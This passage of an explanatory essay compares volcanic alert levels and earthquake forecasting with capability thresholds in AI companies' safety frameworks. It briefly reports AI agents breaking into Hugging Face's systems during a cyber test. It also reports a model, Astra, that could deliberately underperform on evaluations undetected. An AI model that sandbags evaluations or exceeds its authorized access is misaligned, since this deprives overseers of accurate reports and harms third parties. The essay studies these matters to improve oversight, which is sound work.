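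| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected | Red | An eruption with significant ash is imminent, under way or suspected |

In 1989, a Boeing 747 bound for Anchorage flew into ash from Alaska's Redoubt volcano and nearly crashed. Scientists at the Alaska observatory then developed the colour code for pilots and airlines.

The two scales match at the bottom but can differ at the top, where the colours depend on ash. When they differ, a single combined rating would mislead either residents or pilots. Under the definitions, a volcano sending lava towards a town but producing hardly any ash would be at Warning for residents and only Orange for aircraft. A volcano on an uninhabited island that threw ash to cruising altitude could be at Red for aircraft and Watch for people on the ground.

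Observatories also use the levels when activity is declining. Advisory can mean that a volcano is becoming restless, or that its activity has dropped considerably and staff are watching in case it rises again.

The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* uses the label Unassigned, instead of an alert level, for volcanoes with too few instruments on the ground to establish what is normal. If a satellite, a distant seismometer or an eyewitness detects activity there, staff assign a level. When the activity dies down, the volcano goes back to Unassigned rather than Normal, because the observatory still can't tell whether it is quiet. AI monitors would need a similar category for models that nobody has tested properly, because people could otherwise mistake a lack of bad results for evidence of safety.

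### Describing the volcano or telling people what to do

Neither the US nor the New Zealand alert levels include evacuation instructions. GNS Science, the institute that monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, leaves safety advice out of the levels because emergency managers are responsible for it. The country's first official system, in 1994, had no level for a volcano without unrest, and the same level could have conflicting definitions at different volcanoes. The next version had two scales, one for volcanoes that erupt often and one for those reawakening after a long quiet period. Researchers then interviewed 19 scientists and 13 people who used the levels in their work, and spent about three years among the staff who set them. In July 2014, GNS Science adopted a single revised scale for all the active volcanoes it monitors.

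Japan's volcanic alert levels prescribe what people should do. Takagi and Yamasato's *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* describes the five levels that the Japan Meteorological Agency uses at 49 volcanoes. Level 2 covers the area around the crater, where there are often hiking trails. At Level 3, people must keep away from the volcano, while residents stand by and, in some circumstances, elderly people prepare to evacuate. Levels 4 and 5 cover residential areas. Between December 2007 and February 2025, the agency issued Level 2 alerts 95 times, Level 3 alerts 37 times, and Level 4 and Level 5 alerts twice each.

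For each volcano, a council of local officials, forecasters and volcanologists agrees beforehand on likely eruption scenarios, hazard maps and evacuation areas, so local officials already know what to do when the agency raises the alert level. This takes a lot of preparation, and Takagi and Yamasato note that few other countries work so closely with local governments.

The two approaches also differ in what counts as a mistake. If a US observatory moves a volcano to Advisory and the unrest fades, the label was still correct because it only described the unrest. In Japan, every level above 1 comes with a warning that an eruption is possible or under way, so a Level 2 with no eruption is a false alarm. An agency whose levels only describe current activity can avoid false alarms almost entirely, but its users have to judge the risk themselves.

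### How Japan chooses a threshold

If a volcano has erupted under observation, the Japan Meteorological Agency bases its alert thresholds on what instruments recorded beforehand. Takagi and Yamasato give the example of a volcano with three past eruptions that would each have merited Level 2. The busiest days before those eruptions had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. The agency sets the threshold at the lowest figure, 30, so that a repeat of any of the three would trigger a warning.

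Suppose the same volcano once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting. The threshold stays at 30, so another day like that will cause a false alarm. The agency knowingly accepts false alarms to avoid missing eruptions.

The rule doesn't eliminate misses, because the next eruption may give less warning than any before it. If the next eruption comes from the same mix as the last three, each of the four is equally likely to have the weakest signal. There is therefore a 1 in 4 chance that the next one will fall below the threshold. In general, after n observed eruptions the chance is

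1 / (n + 1)

With one past eruption, the chance of a miss is 1 in 2. The agency would need 19 past eruptions to reduce it to 1 in 20, and most volcanoes have far shorter records. The agency could set a lower threshold than the rule gives, but this would cause more false alarms.

At about half of the Japanese volcanoes with alert levels, nobody has observed an eruption, so the agency uses one of two other methods to set the criteria. The first is to use observations from a similar volcano. The agency bases the criteria for Midagahara and Nikko-Shirane on observations at Mount Ontake, because all three are made of andesite, a common volcanic rock. If that is too difficult, it uses the most abnormal value recorded during the volcano's past unrest. For example, if the record is 100 earthquakes in a day, 100 becomes the threshold for Level 2.

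The record-value method is much weaker than the 60-70-30 rule. It uses only readings that did not lead to an eruption, so it can show that a volcano is behaving unusually but not how much activity precedes an eruption. It should at least keep false alarms rare. If a volcano has thirty years of records and isn't changing, the chance that next year will exceed them all is about 1 in 31. But the records can't rule out an eruption after a day with only 20 earthquakes.

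Six volcanoes in the Philippines have alert levels, but only Pinatubo and Taal have numerical criteria for setting them. Staff rely on qualitative descriptions for the other four.

### Ontake in 2014 and Asama in 2019

The 2014 steam eruption of Mount Ontake killed 63 people while the volcano was at Level 1, the lowest alert level. There had been signs of unrest, but they were smaller than those before its previous eruption, in 2007, so the agency did not raise the level. With 2007 as the only guide, the formula above gives an even chance of such a miss. The agency then re-examined the criteria for every volcano with alert levels, and from 2016 it gradually revised and published them.

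Asama, in central Japan, should have been much easier to forecast. Japan opened its first volcano observatory there in 1911, and scientists know the usual warning signs well. The western foot of the mountain swells, deep earthquakes begin months before an eruption, more gas escapes and the crater starts to glow. This pattern appeared five times between 2000 and 2018, each time with an eruption.

Asama had two small eruptions, on 7 and 25 August 2019, without the usual pattern beforehand, and the alert level was still 1 before the first. Takagi and Yamasato later found a different pattern in the seismic records. In July the volcano had produced about 30 low-frequency earthquakes a day, which they attribute to gas moving through the vent. Five days before the first eruption, the number fell to six or fewer. Higher-frequency earthquakes, a sign of rising pressure, had increased from about six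 a day to more than ten, and the crater floor had cooled. Most likely, something partly blocked the vent and pressure built up beneath the blockage. Staff waiting for more heat and more earthquakes of every kind would have thought the volcano was calming down.

In 2024 the agency added criteria for a blocked vent. They compare the average number of earthquakes over the last three days with the average over the last thirty. The level goes up if three things are true at once:

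- Low-frequency earthquakes have averaged at least 25 a day over the thirty days.
- They have now fallen to a tenth of that average or less.
- Higher-frequency earthquakes have risen to at least 1.7 times their own average.

Under these criteria, the agency would have raised the level 75 hours before the first eruption. It would also have been at Level 2 for the second eruption, but only because the agency keeps a raised level in place for about a month. The volcano did not meet all three criteria again before 25 August. A similar change in September, which was not followed by an eruption, would not have met them either.

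This is weak evidence for the rule, because Takagi and Yamasato chose the cut-offs by trial and error to fit those same two eruptions, and three adjustable numbers can easily fit two events. The physical explanation makes the rule more credible, particularly since researchers had already linked the same two kinds of earthquake to a blocked vent at another Japanese volcano, Sakurajima. But the rule will have to be tested on several more eruptions before anyone knows whether it works.

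### How often alert levels give warning

An analysis of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in eleven countries, from 1990 to 2013, compared the start of each eruption with changes in the alert level.

| Category | What happened to the alert level | Eruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Staff never raised it | 75 |
| Too late | Staff first raised it after the eruption began | 76 |
| Premature | Staff raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 |
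| Almost | Staff raised it beforehand, but not high enough | 28 |
| Timely | Staff raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 10 |

Only the last two categories count as successes, and they make up 38 of the 194 eruptions, a little over 19%. Observatories succeeded more often with large eruptions (about 30%), probably because more magma has to force its way up. They also did better at volcanoes with closed vents (29%) than at those with open vents (15%), where small eruptions can come with hardly any build-up.

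Staff raised the alert level before a larger share of eruptions at volcanoes with better instruments. They did so for 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and for 43% at those with three or four seismometers, satellite positioning receivers and gas monitoring. The figure was about 50% at the four best-equipped volcanoes, but with so few volcanoes in that group, the increase from 43% may be chance. Instruments may not explain the whole difference, since governments may install more of them at volcanoes that are easier to forecast or closer to cities.

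The study also counted alerts that ended without an eruption, which made up a third of all alerts issued. It treated them as appropriate because the volcanoes had been restless, and on that basis 55% of alerts were right. Observatories were late far more often than early, with 76 eruptions classed as "too late" and five as "premature". The study concluded that observatories should raise alert levels more freely.

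Japan's results are stricter, because Takagi and Yamasato count every warning without an eruption as a false alarm. They examined 69 periods of unrest between December 2007 and March 2025. The agency had 14 hits, 45 false alarms and 10 misses. Three simple scores follow from those numbers:

- Share of warnings followed by an eruption: 14 / (14 + 45) = 24%
- Share of eruptions with a warning: 14 / (14 + 10) = 58%
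- Threat score: 14 / (14 + 45 + 10) = 0.20

Because the 24% figure leaves out eruptions that came without a warning, an agency could improve it by warning only when an eruption was almost certain, but more hikers would die. An agency could also raise the 58% figure to 100% by keeping every volcano on permanent warning, since that figure leaves out false alarms.

The threat score includes both kinds of error, so neither trick works. It also leaves out the quiet periods when the agency correctly gave no warning. That makes sense for rare events, because an agency that never warned anyone would still be right on the great majority of days. But the score gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. Suppose another agency had 14 hits, 10 false alarms and 45 misses. Its threat score would also be 0.20, although it would have warned of only 24% of eruptions, compared with 58% for Japan. The score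 also doesn't show whether a warning came an hour or a month ahead, or whether the eruption threatened anyone.

The result also depends on what is counted. When Takagi and Yamasato counted days, the combined threat score fell to 0.14. Sakurajima, which erupts so often that its level has never gone back down to 1, scored 0.59. Satsuma-Iojima, which spent years under warning with very few days of eruption, scored 0.002. The agency is probably slow to lower the level at volcanoes it has seldom seen erupt. That may be wise, but each extra day under warning without an eruption lowers the score.

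Takagi and Yamasato's threat score of 0.20 measures something different from the worldwide study's 19%, although they describe the two as consistent. The 19% is a share of eruptions, and the comparable Japanese figure is 58%. The worldwide percentages imply about 59 alerts without an eruption, which would give a threat score of roughly 0.15. Japan does better on both comparisons, though the gap is uncertain because the studies grouped eruptions differently.

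The threat score of 0.20 is low partly because the agency deliberately accepts many false alarms. It sets thresholds at the weakest signal that has ever preceded an eruption, and over half of volcanic unrest worldwide leads to no eruption. Most of the warnings are also Level 2, which mainly closes the area around a crater, so the ten misses are a more serious failure than the false alarms.

### Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

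Many AI developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, most of which check evaluation results against thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks resemble Japan's alert levels more than the American ones because reaching a threshold is supposed to trigger action. But most of these actions are for the company itself to take, such as guarding the model's weights more closely, and the frameworks contain very little guidance for hospitals or power companies.

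OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. For cyberattacks, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

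OpenAI applied this threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), which announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. Without waiting for confirmation, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions in training and testing. Chinese researchers working with yellow and red lines had earlier found that they could not rule out that most of the models they tested were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Acting on "cannot rule out" is similar to the reasoning behind Japan's threshold of 30, since it accepts false alarms to avoid misses.

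On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

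This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but applying the threshold still required judgement. OpenAI did not publish how many systems count as "many", so outsiders cannot check the rating as they could check a count of 30 earthquakes. The vagueness probably did little harm here because OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, but a company under pressure to release a model could use it to choose the less cautious one.

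OpenAI released the model two days after confirming its Critical rating, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company had judged the added safeguards sufficient, and it restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. A Critical rating is therefore unlike Level 5 in Japan, which is an instruction to get away from the danger. The rating describes what the model could do without safeguards, and the company then decides how much risk remains with them in place. Anyone who sees only the label could easily overestimate or underestimate that remaining risk.

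*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came near the Critical threshold.

Anthropic has moved further from using ranked levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy matched capability levels to required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main parts of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside review, while notes on the AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. A risk report resembles the detailed bulletin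 an observatory issues with an alert level. It can explain much more than a level alone, but it is harder to act on quickly, and readers cannot tell in advance which finding will lead to which action.

### Early warning evaluations and safety buffers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses the terms closest to an observatory's. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks. Each danger has its own thresholds, so a model can reach a threshold for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, much as a volcano can have different ratings for towns and aircraft.

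Google doesn't want to discover that a model has already passed a critical level, so it uses early warning evaluations. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced these tests, it planned to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached the level. The current framework sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level. The gap between them is a safety buffer, and it has to be wide enough to cover any progress before the next full assessment:

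alert threshold = critical level − (fastest likely progress × time until the next assessment)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model becomes critically dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, models improve by at most 5 points a month, and Google assesses them every three months. The alert threshold should be 80 − 15 = 65. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the framework allows Google either to lower the alert threshold to 50 or to keep it at 65 and test every six weeks. If safeguards take another two months to build, the gap between the alert threshold and 80 has to cover that time too.

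Like Gemini 3 Pro before it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to part of Google's account reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents. A buffer between the two levels should produce such results, and one or two models are too few to call the warning a failure.

The framework also lets Google move the alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This is sometimes reasonable, since a test can turn out to be much easier than its designers thought. But the Japanese agency does not raise its threshold of 30 earthquakes a day after a day with 40 ends harmlessly. If a company raises its threshold after each harmless crossing, the threshold will eventually be too high to give any warning. Outsiders could judge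 whether this was happening if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

### Setting thresholds before any disaster

The buffer formula needs a critical level to subtract from, but nobody has seen a frontier AI system cause harm on the scale these policies are meant to prevent. AI companies are in the same position as the Japanese agency is with a volcano that nobody has seen erupt. They cannot use the 60-70-30 rule because they have no list of disasters with a test score for each.

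Google's staff imagine the main ways a model could foreseeably lead to severe harm, then set the critical level at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. If they overlook a way that requires less capability, the threshold will be too high, and testing models against it won't reveal the mistake. Scientists made the same kind of oversight with the blocked vent at Asama, a volcano they had watched for more than a century.

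Borrowing from a similar case works better for some dangers than for others. People have carried out thousands of cyberattacks, and investigators know what skills many of them required, so a company can check whether a model has those skills. There is no obvious similar case for an AI system that escapes human control. Even between volcanoes the method is risky, since Midagahara and Nikko-Shirane may behave differently from Ontake, and Ontake's own record was not enough to warn of its 2014 eruption.

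Raising the alert level whenever a measurement sets a new record would hardly work for AI. A volcano that isn't changing rarely sets a new record, but developers build each frontier model to beat the last one. The level would therefore rise at nearly every major release, and people would soon stop paying attention. A new record is more useful for deciding when to test. Google does something like this when it checks whether a new version is enough of an advance to need another full assessment.

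One of Google's thresholds relies on a historical baseline. A model reaches it if Google has used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Outsiders can at least understand what this threshold measures, but a model reaches it only after progress has sped up, so any advance notice has to come from the alert threshold below it.

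Many thresholds are also worded too loosely for anyone to score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies have since revised some of these policies, but loose wording remains. For example, Google's current threshold for cyberattacks is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

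Volcanologists have no numerical criteria for four of the six Philippine volcanoes, so it would be unfair to demand more precision from AI companies. But unlike AI companies, volcanologists usually have no commercial interest in how they apply a qualitative description. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their own risk relative to competitors, whereas an observatory would not treat one volcano as safer because another was equally dangerous. Google's framework still allows the company to treat the added risk from releasing a model as low if another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

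### What would count as a hit or a miss

Scoring an AI threshold as Takagi and Yamasato scored Japan's warnings requires deciding what event the threshold is supposed to warn of. Severe harm, the obvious choice, has two problems. It is too rare to score against. And if a company rates a model Critical, adds good safeguards and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the rating was a false alarm or the safeguards worked. Volcanologists don't have the second problem, because evacuating a town does not stop the eruption.

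In the breach that Constantin's title refers to, AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The breach counts as a miss if the threshold was supposed to warn of any real break-in by a model, but not if it was supposed to warn only of harm costing billions of dollars. The Japanese agency avoids such arguments over definitions by including even small eruptions near a crater, since they can kill hikers.

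For now, a better event to score is whether the model has the capability itself. A threshold describes what a model can do without safeguards, and other people can check within months whether a model meets it. If a company rates a model below its threshold for cyberattacks, and independent testers with better tools then get the model to do what the threshold describes, the rating is a miss. If the company rates a model above the threshold, the rating is a hit if experts can get the model to do what the threshold describes, and a false alarm if they cannot after working hard for several months. The testers would need access to the model without its safeguards, and the company would have to write the threshold clearly enough for both sides to agree on the result.

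Early warning evaluations need a separate score because their purpose is to give notice. For these evaluations, a hit is an alert followed by a model that reaches the critical level within a stated time, such as a year. OpenAI's August 7 announcement would count as a hit, because the company confirmed the rating 25 days later. But OpenAI made both judgements about the same model and from overlapping evidence, so this mostly shows that the company was consistent. An outside body should make the second judgement, and a later section considers which one.

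Scorers would also have to decide what to count. The Japanese agency can count separate periods because a volcano's alert level rises and falls. A model does not become less capable when left alone, and new tools may make it more capable. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, and if all its later flagship models are High or above, users will learn as little from the label as they do from Sakurajima's permanent warning. Counting each new model once for each type of danger would avoid giving credit for every day an old rating remained true.

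OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. If testers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, a low score is not evidence that the ability is absent. That score should not be counted, and the right label is Unassigned.

Japan took more than 17 years to record 69 periods of volcanic unrest. AI developers could build a record of that size much faster. If three companies each released four models a year and rated each one for three dangers, they would produce 72 ratings in two years. Successive models from one company are similar, so these ratings would carry less information than ratings of 72 separate volcanoes, but they would still be enough to show whether a company's thresholds usually miss what outside testers find.

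## Forecasting rare events in probabilities

Premise 3 of the argument for an AI observatory is that someone can estimate the chance of harm and others can check the estimates. Seismologists do both for aftershocks, using two simple laws and records of many earthquakes. Volcanologists have much less data and rely more on judgement. AI forecasters have a lot of data on what models can do, but none on disasters of the size they worry about most.

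### Predictions and forecasts

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* defines a prediction as a statement that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given region, period and magnitude range, and a forecast as a probability, above zero and below one, that it will happen. For example, "An earthquake of magnitude 6 or more will strike within 50 kilometres of Naples in March" is a prediction, and people can check it by April. If the statement instead gave a 0.1% chance of such an earthquake, it would be a forecast, and nothing that happened in March could prove it wrong. People can check such forecasts only by comparing a large set of them with what happened.

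The international commission's report evaluates sets of forecasts by their reliability and skill. Forecasts are reliable if events happen about as often as predicted, and skillful if they do better than some reference method. A forecast that Italy will have an earthquake above magnitude 4 next year is very reliable, but it shows no skill, because anyone with a list of past Italian earthquakes could make it.

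Officials can turn a forecast into a prediction by sounding an alarm whenever the probability passes a threshold. This discards information, since a 2% chance and a 60% chance can set off the same alarm. It works especially badly if the probability of a large earthquake never rises above 1%, because the agency will miss every large earthquake if it sets the threshold above 1%, and about 99% or more of its alarms will be false if it sets the threshold lower.

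### Two laws of earthquakes

Small earthquakes outnumber large ones by a steady factor. The Gutenberg-Richter law gives the number N of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region over some period:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so each one-unit increase in magnitude cuts the number of earthquakes to about a tenth. An active fault system has about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. Seismologists can therefore count small earthquakes for several years and estimate how often large ones should happen, even if no instrument there has ever recorded one. The law must stop holding at some magnitude, because a fault's length limits the size of its earthquakes, and that upper limit is difficult to estimate.

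Aftershocks become less frequent with time. The Omori-Utsu law gives the number per day, n, at a time t after the first earthquake:

n(t) = k / (t + c)ᵖ

Here k measures how many aftershocks the earthquake produces, c is a small constant that keeps the formula finite at the start, and p is usually about 1. When p is 1, the second day has about half as many aftershocks as the first, and the tenth day about a tenth as many. The law describes aftershocks well as a group, but the time and place of any single aftershock are random. Jones and Reasenberg (1996), in *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California*, compare this with the statistics that life insurers use.

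### Working out one aftershock probability

Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones had combined the two laws in 1989, and USGS still uses their formula:

R(t) = 10^(a + b(Mₘ − M)) × (t + c)^(−p)

R is the number of aftershocks of magnitude M or more per day, and Mₘ is the magnitude of the mainshock, the earthquake that set them off. The constant a now measures how many aftershocks a typical mainshock in the region produces. For California, Reasenberg and Jones found average values of a = −1.67, b = 0.91, p = 1.08 and c = 0.05, with time in days.

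Suppose a magnitude 6 earthquake struck a California town a week ago. The mayor wants to know the chance of an aftershock of magnitude 5 or more in the next thirty days, from day 7 to day 37 after the earthquake.

1. The first factor is 10^(−1.67 + 0.91 × 1) = 10^(−0.76), or about 0.174.
2. Adding up the second factor over the thirty days means integrating it, which gives (7.05^(−0.08) − 37.05^(−0.08)) / 0.08, or about 1.33.
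3. The expected number of such aftershocks is 0.174 × 1.33, or about 0.231.
4. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.231), or about 21%.

The last step is necessary because the average of 0.231 counts every aftershock in the few cases with two or more, so the chance of having any is slightly lower than 23.1%. The probability also depends heavily on when the thirty days begin. It is 66% if they begin about a quarter of an hour after the mainshock and 0.8% if they begin a year later.

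The formula also covers aftershocks larger than the mainshock. In the example, the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 6 or more is about 2.8%. Japan's official aftershock forecasts used to leave this possibility out, in effect giving it a probability of zero. In 2016 an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 struck Kumamoto, and one of magnitude 7.3 followed 28 hours later. According to Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024), the Japan Meteorological Agency then stopped issuing aftershock forecasts for the first week after a mainshock.

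The mayor's 21% is an average for California, and individual mainshocks vary a lot. USGS therefore treats *a* as uncertain and adjusts it as aftershocks arrive. If a mainshock produces half as many aftershocks as expected in its first few days, the forecast for the next month falls too. The 21% is also probably a little high, because *Updated California aftershock parameters* (2018) found fewer aftershocks per mainshock than Reasenberg and Jones had. The process is automated, so the first forecast appears about 20 minutes after a mainshock of magnitude 4 or more in the continental United States, according to Page in *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities in California*.

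The formula attributes every aftershock to the mainshock, although a large aftershock can trigger many of its own. In a newer family of models called ETAS, for "epidemic-type aftershock sequence", every earthquake can trigger others, much as each infected person can infect more people. Because the forecast has to account for aftershocks of earthquakes that haven't happened yet, seismologists simulate the sequence thousands of times and count how often a damaging earthquake appears.

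### A thousand times more likely and still below 1%

Short-term models sometimes give a large earthquake 100 to 1,000 times its normal probability. The commission's main finding about short-term forecasts was that the probability usually stays below 1% a day even after such an increase. It considered most of these increases highly uncertain, but tests on new earthquakes had confirmed some increases of 10 to 100 times.

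The final probability stays low because the starting probability is tiny. If a fault has a large earthquake once every 300 years on average, the chance on an ordinary day is about 1 in 110,000. A thousandfold increase brings it to 0.9%. According to a later calculation, the chance near L'Aquila on the day before its earthquake was about a hundred times normal but still well below 1%.

Even on the most dangerous days, seismologists' best information implies that a large earthquake is very unlikely. This limits what any monitor of rare disasters can offer, and seismologists know far more about aftershocks than anyone knows about AI catastrophes. An AI observatory that worked equally well would mostly report small probabilities, and a report of 50% would be a reason to check its methods.

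### The earthquake that was due by 1993

Seismologists once hoped to get much higher probabilities from faults that seemed to slip on a schedule. The best candidate was a section of the San Andreas fault at Parkfield in central California. It had produced six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 since 1857, most recently in 1966, at an average interval of 22 years. USGS estimated with 95% confidence that the next would come before January 1993, and researchers installed instruments to record it. The earthquake came in 2004, in the predicted place and at about the predicted size, but more than ten years late.

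One failure at 95% confidence could be bad luck, so the assumption behind the number is worth checking. USGS assumed that the intervals between earthquakes had a standard deviation of only about 4.4 years, a fifth of their 22-year average. If the intervals followed a bell curve with that spread, the chance of a gap of 38 years or more would be about 1 in 7,000. If the earthquakes came at random, at the same average rate, the chance would be e^(−38/22), or about 18%. The second assumption fits what happened far better, but the historical record had only five intervals for choosing between the two.

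Two similar experiments also failed. Great earthquakes had struck Japan's Tokai region every 117 years on average, most recently in 1854. Japanese scientists expected another, but it had not come by the time the commission reported in 2011. German and Turkish researchers chose a valley on the North Anatolian fault, but a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck farther west in 1999, outside the period they had forecast.

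### Testing models on earthquakes that have not happened yet

A researcher who already knows which earthquakes happened can adjust a model until it fits them, often without meaning to. As a rule of thumb, Mizrahi and colleagues treat a model's score on past earthquakes as an upper limit on how well it will do on future ones.

In prospective testing, seismologists agree on the region, the range of magnitudes, the official list of earthquakes and the scoring rule before the data arrive. An international partnership, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, then runs the models. Modellers hand over their code, cannot change it during the test and take no part in the scoring.

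A model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This rewards forecasting earthquakes that occur and penalises forecasting ones that don't. Suppose model A forecasts 0.02 earthquakes a day in some area and model B forecasts 0.01. On a day with one earthquake, A gains about 0.68 on B, and on every quiet day it loses 0.01. A will finish ahead only if earthquakes occur more often than about once every 70 days. Raising every earthquake probability to be on the safe side therefore won't reliably improve a model's score, although it would if the scorers counted only misses.

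The largest test covered California from August 2007 to August 2018. *A Database of Ten Years of Prospective Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts in California* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes 27 models from nine research groups, which produced over 50,000 daily forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) scored the models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 95% of the models were consistent with the magnitudes of those earthquakes and two-thirds with their locations, but only a quarter with their number. Newer models did better than older ones.

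Researchers built hybrid models that combined several kinds of data and looked better than a standard benchmark on past earthquakes. But *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models* found that none was significantly better on 40 new Californian earthquakes between 2011 and 2020. In Italy, *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) found that the best models used more than a century of records and information about faults. The models' ranking was stable over time, which suggests that ten years is long enough to tell good models from bad ones there. No model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

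Forecasting models still struggle with swarms, in which many similar earthquakes occur without a clear mainshock. Serafini and Bayona (2026) found that the newer UCERF3-ETAS model beat the older Californian models in most periods, but that its advantage over some of them disappeared during swarms, which a single average score would not have shown.

Even this large experiment provides little evidence about damaging earthquakes. The main test periods, which began in January 2013 and totaled about five and a half years, contained 169 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more but only 13 of magnitude 4.95 or more. In the supplementary material by Bayona and colleagues, the scores for the larger earthquakes vary widely because a single earthquake can change the models' ranking. Seismologists trust the models for larger earthquakes partly because the Gutenberg-Richter law relates the frequency of larger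 earthquakes to that of smaller ones.

### Event trees for volcanoes

A volcano may have erupted only two or three times in recorded history, so volcanologists cannot fit a formula to its eruptions as seismologists do with aftershocks. They often use an event tree instead. They divide the path to a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole path.

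Here is an invented example for a restless volcano above a town, covering the next month:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Rising magma is causing the unrest | 0.6 |
| The magma reaches the surface | 0.3 |
| The eruption is explosive | 0.5 |
| A hot flow of gas and ash reaches the town | 0.2 |

The chance that the flow hits the town is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.018, or 1.8%. Staff can use different evidence to estimate each step: gas measurements for the first, records of unrest at similar volcanoes for the second, old deposits for the third and a map of the valleys for the fourth. When new data arrive, they change only the probability of the step affected. If gas readings make it certain that magma is rising, the 0.6 becomes 1 and the chance of the flow hitting the town increases to 3%.

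Small errors multiply too. If every probability in the table is too low by a third, so that the true values are 0.9, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.3, the real chance is about 9%, five times the estimate. Omitted branches are harder to notice. This tree has no branch for a steam explosion, so it would leave out a serious danger to hikers near the crater.

The probabilities must also be conditional. Large eruptions are more likely to be explosive and to send flows a long way, so the 0.2 has to be the chance that a flow reaches the town in an explosive eruption. If a volcanologist uses the average for all eruptions, the total will probably be too low.

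### Weighting experts by their record

When there is no data for a step, volcanologists ask experts. Experts are often overconfident about their own subject, which can make a simple average of their answers unreliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method that tests the experts first. Scientists used it for many years on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995.

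The organisers ask each expert questions from the field to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about eighteen of the answers. An expert whose ranges contain only nine is almost certainly overconfident, since a calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in a million tests. Very wide ranges would contain every answer but be uninformative, so the method also rewards narrow ones. Experts who do well on both counts get most of the weight on the questions the group needs to answer.

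The weights can change the result considerably. If one expert puts the chance of an eruption at 40% and another at 5%, the plain average is 22.5%. But if the first expert did much better on the test questions and gets 90% of the weight, the combined estimate is 36.5%.

The method assumes that people who are well calibrated on the test questions will also be well calibrated on the real ones. This assumption is reasonable when both sets of questions concern the same volcano over the next few months, but much less certain when the real questions concern something that has never happened.

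### Extrapolating what AI can do

Trend extrapolation is the AI forecasting method closest to an aftershock formula. Forecasters plot models' test scores against release dates, fit a line and extend it. New scores come out with every major release, so people can check the forecasts within months.

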